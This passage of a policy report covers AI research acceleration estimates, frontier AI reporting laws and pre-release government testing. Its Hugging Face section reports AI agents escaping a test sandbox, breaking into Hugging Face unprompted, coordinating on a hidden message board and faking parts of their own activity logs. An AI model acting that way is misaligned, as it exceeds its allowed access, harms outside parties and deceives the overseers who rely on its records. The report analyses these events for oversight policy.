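Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing details of its methods could help competitors catch up and so speed up the progress METR was measuring. But government officials with security clearances are not competitors, and whether such findings should go to officials, the public or both is a separate question.

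As part of the work, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached any conclusion, so nobody outside the company has verified the compute shares it published in September.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the productivity of a company's researchers would not double its progress, because progress also depends on other inputs. Ajeya Cotra calculates how much more productive the researchers would have to be for progress to double in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

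Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If better methods produced a share m of past growth and compute keeps growing as before, growth from methods has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/m to double total growth. This factor is 2.5 if methods accounted for two-thirds of past growth and 3 if they accounted for half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

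Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of new methods = √(labor × experiments)

If the company runs no more experiments, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

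The square root assumption is generous because it lets extra labor make up for a shortage of experiments fairly easily. Demirer and colleagues found much less flexibility in ordinary software production. With their elasticity and equal weights, unlimited labor would raise the rate by only 26%. AI research is probably more flexible than that, since a good researcher can choose experiments that need less computing power. Still, either AI research is much more flexible or something besides faster researchers explains part of the acceleration.

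Other estimates are lower, though they measure slightly different things. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' total output, if the code was as good and concise as before. This was a personal estimate, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

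In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR had reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high. People notice that they are working faster more easily than they notice that some of the extra work was not worth doing.

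### The August report and the acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for this kind of progress. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the trigger requires that the company observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that AI plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

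Anthropic's periodic risk reports are supposed to show how close the company is to automating research. After the February report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research. The case relied in part on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its size and wording and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

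In its next report, published in mid-August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating because the best task-based tests had saturated. A test that every new model passes can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold.

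*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, both of which METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

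METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was "less than two", which METR thought was less informative than "roughly two". Both phrases are accurate, but because the threshold was 2, an official who read the public wording would have thought the company was still short of it, while one who read the private version would have started preparing.

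In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in documents filed before a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. The company attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

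That was 118 days after July 15. If METR was right about the July models, the warning was nearly four months late, and time horizons would have roughly doubled in the meantime.

People could reasonably disagree about the date, because METR measured progress against the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average, an acceleration of 1.9 on METR's measure is about 1.6 on the policy's. A trigger works better when the company publishes a numerical baseline in advance.

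### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's assessment was an early example of an increasingly common arrangement. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
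|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff, with other evaluators on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Much of what an employee would see | What falls within each group's agreed scope |
| Power over publication | The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports | The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

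Anthropic wants its evaluators to have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like those Anthropic published in September. This access would deal with much of the self-rating problem, because an evaluator who can read the underlying tasks can check whether Claude rated them sensibly.

A company's right to ask for delays in publishing findings matters more in AI than in most fields. If OpenAI delayed a finding by three months, at the current pace time horizons would grow by nearly 80% in that time, and readers would learn about models the company had already replaced.

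Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, are government employees with a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR has access by invitation, and it acknowledged in its assessment that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it similar help. Free use of a model is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee. Personal ties are harder to avoid, because evaluators and companies recruit from the same small group of specialists. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

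The effort is modest. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work. Keeping a team of that size at five companies all year would take a dozen or so specialists. A government could easily afford that, but a nonprofit that depends on donations may find it harder. Six companies have also voluntarily committed, under the White House Accord, to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

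### Forecasters change their dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly moved in August, although it had improved its methods. On November 10, within a week of METR's findings, the project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason.

The forecast is for what the group calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before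 2028.

They first separated the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. If the pace is about 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone brings it to about 1.7 times the old pace. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
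| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that workers report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the figure of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. An error there would shift several of the dates at once. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modeling might contain mistakes, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

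Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. When something so unlikely seems to have happened, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a reader initially thought the chance was 4%, and METR's method would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real. If the method would also report one 10% of the time when it wasn't real, the reader should now put the chance at 25%. If that false-report rate were 2%, the chance would be about 63%. Outsiders need the redacted evidence to judge which rate is closer to the truth, and without it, sensible people can draw very different conclusions from the same assessment.

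Not everyone was surprised. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz reports that several other well-known commentators had shortened their forecasts by November 18, but also records many skeptics.

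The revised forecast matters most for planning projects that take one to two years. An 18-month program started in November 2026 would finish in May 2028, which is early enough if the critical date is the end of 2028 but too late if it is 2027. Even without accepting the new forecast, a government could divide the program so that the most urgent parts finish within six months. It would lose little by doing so if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

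### Reasons not to look

A company that promises to act when its models cross a capability threshold has a reason to avoid finding out that they have. Without lying, it can put off a difficult test, keep using one on which its models already score near the maximum, or choose the low end of a range for the public version of a report.

Companies also have reasons to measure progress, since they need to know whether their own tools work and a high figure may impress investors. Anthropic published its 26% figure a few weeks before it filed to sell shares. Its August report, if anything, understated progress. Outsiders therefore cannot correct a company's figures by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates.

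The wording of a trigger can reduce a company's temptation to delay. If Anthropic's policy had mentioned only observed progress, the company could have waited in November for better measurements while its models kept improving.

Fixed dates for testing help too. A company that has to run the same tests every three months cannot quietly skip an awkward one, and outsiders will notice if it drops a measure it used to publish. A policy could also require the company to assume that a model has a dangerous ability if it scores close to the maximum on a test for it, until a harder test shows that it does not. Developers would then have a good reason to pay for harder tests.

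## Legal duties to report to governments

METR could examine Anthropic's models because the company allowed it. A reporting law does not depend on a company's goodwill, and it can specify what the company must report, to whom and how soon. Under the first American attempt at such a requirement, officials would have learned about some models before training began, but most of the laws now in force require much less.

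### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the federal government about their plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

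In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports routine. A company would report every quarter whether it planned to start such a training run within the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Under the Defense Production Act, willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

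This duty would have given officials early warning, because a company that planned in January to start training in June would have had to report the plan months before the model existed. The first report would have shown only the size of the training run, but officials could have used the time to arrange testers and ask for results as they came in.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never adopted the rule. No general federal duty has replaced it, and the government relies mainly on voluntary agreements to test models before release.

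### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law creates three main reports:

- When it releases a new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
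- Every three months, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
- Any frontier developer tells the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

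A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Only the summary on internal use can give the state warning of a model before its release, and it has gaps. A developer can file on a different schedule if that schedule is reasonable. The summary covers "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a new model has nothing to summarize. Claude Mythos Preview took six weeks to go from internal use to public announcement. If a company files every 90 days, there is a 53% chance that a period that long will fall between two filings.

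The incident report mostly records harm that has already happened, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

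According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers amended earlier versions of the bill to limit some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and make the assessments of internal use confidential. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under this clause if they fail to.

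Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies comply. Critics have twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI rejected the first complaint (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, a group called the Midas Project made the second, saying that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

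#### Protection for employees who speak out

An employee can warn the government about something that no company report mentions. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

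The act strongly protects the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming in a training run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law and is little help if the event breaks no law. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the bill, and the act would probably not cover outside evaluators such as the METR staff at Anthropic.

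### New York, Illinois and the question of federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing. The act requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what an incident report must contain: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. California requires the same information.

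The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a guide by Braidwood (2026), who runs the company GLACIS. The act also requires private reports on internal use, so like SB 53 it offers some warning as well as a record. Its main advantage is that the new office can write rules and so could, for example, ask for more detail as models change, without waiting for the legislature.

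Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes requirements to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, and to report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that fines match New York's and that most duties start in 2027. Outside audits, which neither of the other two states requires, begin in 2028.

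A federal law could override all three state acts. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September senators proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Neither proposal has become law, and the state acts still stand.

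Under SB 53, California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and the law firm Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York. A company could then send one report to the federal government instead of several to the states. An override that removed the state duties before a federal one was working would leave a gap in reporting.

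### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing power before they train, the Commission can learn that a large model is coming while training is still under way, but not what the model will be able to do.

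The Act also requires companies to test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must give the Commission a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) notes that the Code also asks for a description of how the model has been used, including in developing other models. This information is useful, but the Commission may receive it only after months of internal use.

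The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Companies launching new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

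The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is its weak point, because a company that kept its best model for its own staff could argue that most of the duties did not apply.

| Law | First notice to the government | Incident deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule proposed in 2024 (never adopted) | Up to six months before a large training run | No separate duty | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison |
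| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk, usually every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Private report on internal use | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Regular summary of internal-use risk | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
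| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold | 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to do either. According to Mission Local, METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

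Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the state laws applied. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and nobody had died, been injured or suffered damage on a catastrophic scale. That left the provision on deceptive models, which has three conditions:

- The model has to deceive its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear at the time whether they had tried to hide it.
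- The deception has to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, so the attack on a real company arguably qualified.
- The incident has to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and the link to a future disaster was distant.

California decided that the law did not apply. On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, published later that month, strengthens the case on the first condition because it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

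The public learned of the break-in from the two companies. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said that its agents had carried it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but it does not say when that contact took place.

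A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the event did not meet the definition of a reportable incident. Widening the definition alone would not have helped much either. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 21, California's 15-day deadline would have been August 5, two weeks after the company told the public. But OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. If the law had required a report on that within 15 days, the state would have heard by the middle of June, a month before Hugging Face's announcement.

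In Europe, a serious cybersecurity breach falls under the Code's five-day deadline. But one of the models was unreleased, the agents were taking part in a test, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such tests entirely outside the Act.

#### What the authorities did next

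California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the suit relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

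According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reporting law should require companies to disclose such figures, but the state got this one only by investigating after an attack. Even then, the complaint says, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fine.

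By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The investigations will probably have to settle what the research exemption covers. If it covers tests that damage outsiders, the Commission's new powers will be of little use against similar break-ins.

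### Proposals for earlier reports

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not another escape that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the website GitHub. A government that wants warning needs to hear about harmless escapes like that one.

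Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how informative an event is. A company would report anything unexpected that points to advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposes a failure of its safeguards. They want agencies to be able to refine the list of reportable events, since an event that is informative this year may be routine the next. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because nobody can know every relevant question before a serious incident.

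*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers submit reports whether or not an incident has occurred. The reports would cover any model that does important work inside the company, such as writing training code or running experiments, even if customers can use it too. They would answer four groups of questions.

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
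|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, and any jump over public models in areas such as hacking |
| Use | Which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, and roughly how many staff have access |

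The paper suggests updating the test scores at every major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Without the rule about major changes, a model like Mythos could go unreported between two quarterly filings. The questions about use may stay useful longer than the test scores, since the paper acknowledges that the best models may already be approaching the maximum score on the tests it recommends.

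In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework on the use of AI to build AI. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving Washington a closer look at that work, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Like the reports the 2024 rule would have required, these disclosures could reach officials before the resulting model exists. They would show something about the pace of research as well as the size of a training run.

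Anthropic's acceleration threshold shows how a fixed reporting schedule might give governments earlier notice. METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, and Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met it. A report due within 90 days of July 15 would have arrived by October 13, four weeks before the announcement. It would have been useful only if it included the estimate itself, because Anthropic had concluded in August that it was still below the threshold.

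### Cost

Reporting takes staff time, and some of the people who write the reports would otherwise be fixing the problem. For routine reports, the burden looks small beside the cost of training a frontier model. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each, which is two months of one person's work.

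Incident reporting is harder because the report is due when the company is busiest. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full account once the danger has passed. They think companies could take longer to provide the details for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in.

Smaller companies might still suffer more than large ones. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports an expert's view that a stronger SB 53 could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The $500 million revenue test protects most startups from the heavier duties, but a new duty to monitor every model in training would need a similar limit to protect them.

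Reporting also carries a less visible risk to confidentiality. If a report that mentions a large new training run leaked, a rival could learn what is coming. California reduces this risk by letting only officials who need the information see the reports on internal use, but this also limits who can act on them. The state may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these reports may contain the information most relevant to national security.

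### Thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains why a frontier model is hard to define. A broad definition burdens companies whose models are fairly harmless, while a narrow one misses dangerous models.

Computing power is a convenient test because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. But the amount needed for a given ability falls as research advances. If it falls to a third of its previous level each year, the slowest rate among the estimates Barnett cites, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. A model with the same abilities would then be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

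California's legislators expected this, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. But changing them requires a new law, and New York's power to make rules may be quicker. A government could also keep the computing threshold for routine reports and add a second test based on measured ability, so that an efficient but dangerous model would still be covered.

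Vague words such as "deceptive" are also a problem, because a company can always interpret them in a way that leaves it with nothing to report. A plainer trigger would work better, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, which can usually be checked in a log.

### Agencies that cannot read the reports

California's reports go to an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. Its officials can make little use of a summary of how an AI model might evade its developer's control if they cannot judge whether the reasoning is sound. SB 53 gives them little to check the summary against. A California Assembly analysis describes developers' task as explaining "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which leaves the choice of method to the developers.

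*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, accepts that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report still defends the law as a first step, because the law produces evidence for later policies. One member of the group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has hired at least one person who knows the subject.

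Outside auditors are another option, and Illinois will require them from 2028. The three states could also share specialists, since the same few companies will send them similar reports. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government should lead where national security is at stake, because states often lack the expertise.

Even a small team can do a lot if it is allowed to ask questions. For example, Anthropic's public August report states that AI has sped up research by less than a factor of two. An official can ask for a more precise figure without being able to train a model.

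## Government testing before a model is released

A reporting law gives officials a developer's description of its model. Pre-release access lets a government or outside tester use the model before the developer offers it to customers. Officials can then try the model themselves and look for abilities that nobody thought to report.

Before 2026, the US government already had access to some AI models ahead of their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that let the standards agency NIST use major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results. On June 2, 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the national security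 agencies a leading role.

### From the first approach to the release

Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can start by asking the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". Asking is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other companies' models.

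The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Keeping the benchmark secret is somewhat useful, because a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also means that developers can't tell in advance whether their models will be covered. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, the process would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons.

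If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the model from leaks and theft. Officials presumably have to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order does not specify whether the time spent on that testing counts towards the 30 days.

The agencies may share their findings with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to publish them. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse is the part of the order most likely to ensure that a worrying test result leads to a fix. It opened in mid-July, about two weeks late, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for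 it in its 2027 budget.

Finally, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can secure their systems. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concluded in its briefing *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release a model.

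### Why 90 days became 30

A nearly identical draft in May allowed the government 90 days. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when Trump called it off. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The shorter window seems to have been a concession to people who worried about delays.

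Their worry was reasonable. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer that waited 90 days would fall about 3.5 points behind competitors that did not wait, and a developer that waited 30 days would fall about 1.2 points behind. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points in November, so a 90-day delay could have erased most of its lead.

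In 30 days, an agency can run its benchmark, let experts attack copies of important systems, and warn the operators most at risk. In 90 days, those operators could also make many of the repairs. For comparison, the partners in Project Glasswing had nine weeks.

However, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. A 30-day review followed by nine weeks with partners would give 93 days of warning, slightly more than a 90-day review followed immediately by a public release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the cut to 30 days a very small concession, which is fair only if partners get enough time.

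### Two releases in the summer of 2026

The administration intervened in two releases before it had finished designing the process.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to both models |
| June 26 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
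| July 1 | Anthropic's models return |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| August 4 | The White House discusses the finished framework with AI companies |

The June 12 controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the controls partly to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department let Anthropic reactivate the models at the start of July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

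The models were unavailable for 19 days, less time than a full 30-day review would have taken. But the interruption did more damage than a delay before launch would have, because customers were already using the models. This is a good argument for testing earlier. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on products that the government can switch off without published criteria.

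The government intervened before GPT-5.6 was released to the public. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and what the models could do. It had planned to open the models to everyone, but at the officials' request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the officials. The approval came 12 days later, which left the partners little time for repairs. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the norm.

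De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations had early access by August and that the government had not explained how it chose them. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and were running an "almost vibes-based system".

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

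Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were among the companies at the August 4 meeting, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. This was a change of position for Meta, whose chief executive, Zuckerberg, had opposed the May draft.

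The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Companies are to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This gives officials an accurate picture of what customers will receive, including the safeguards, but testing an earlier version would give them more warning.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. American developers of open models might want to take part, if only because customers may prefer a model that the government has reviewed.

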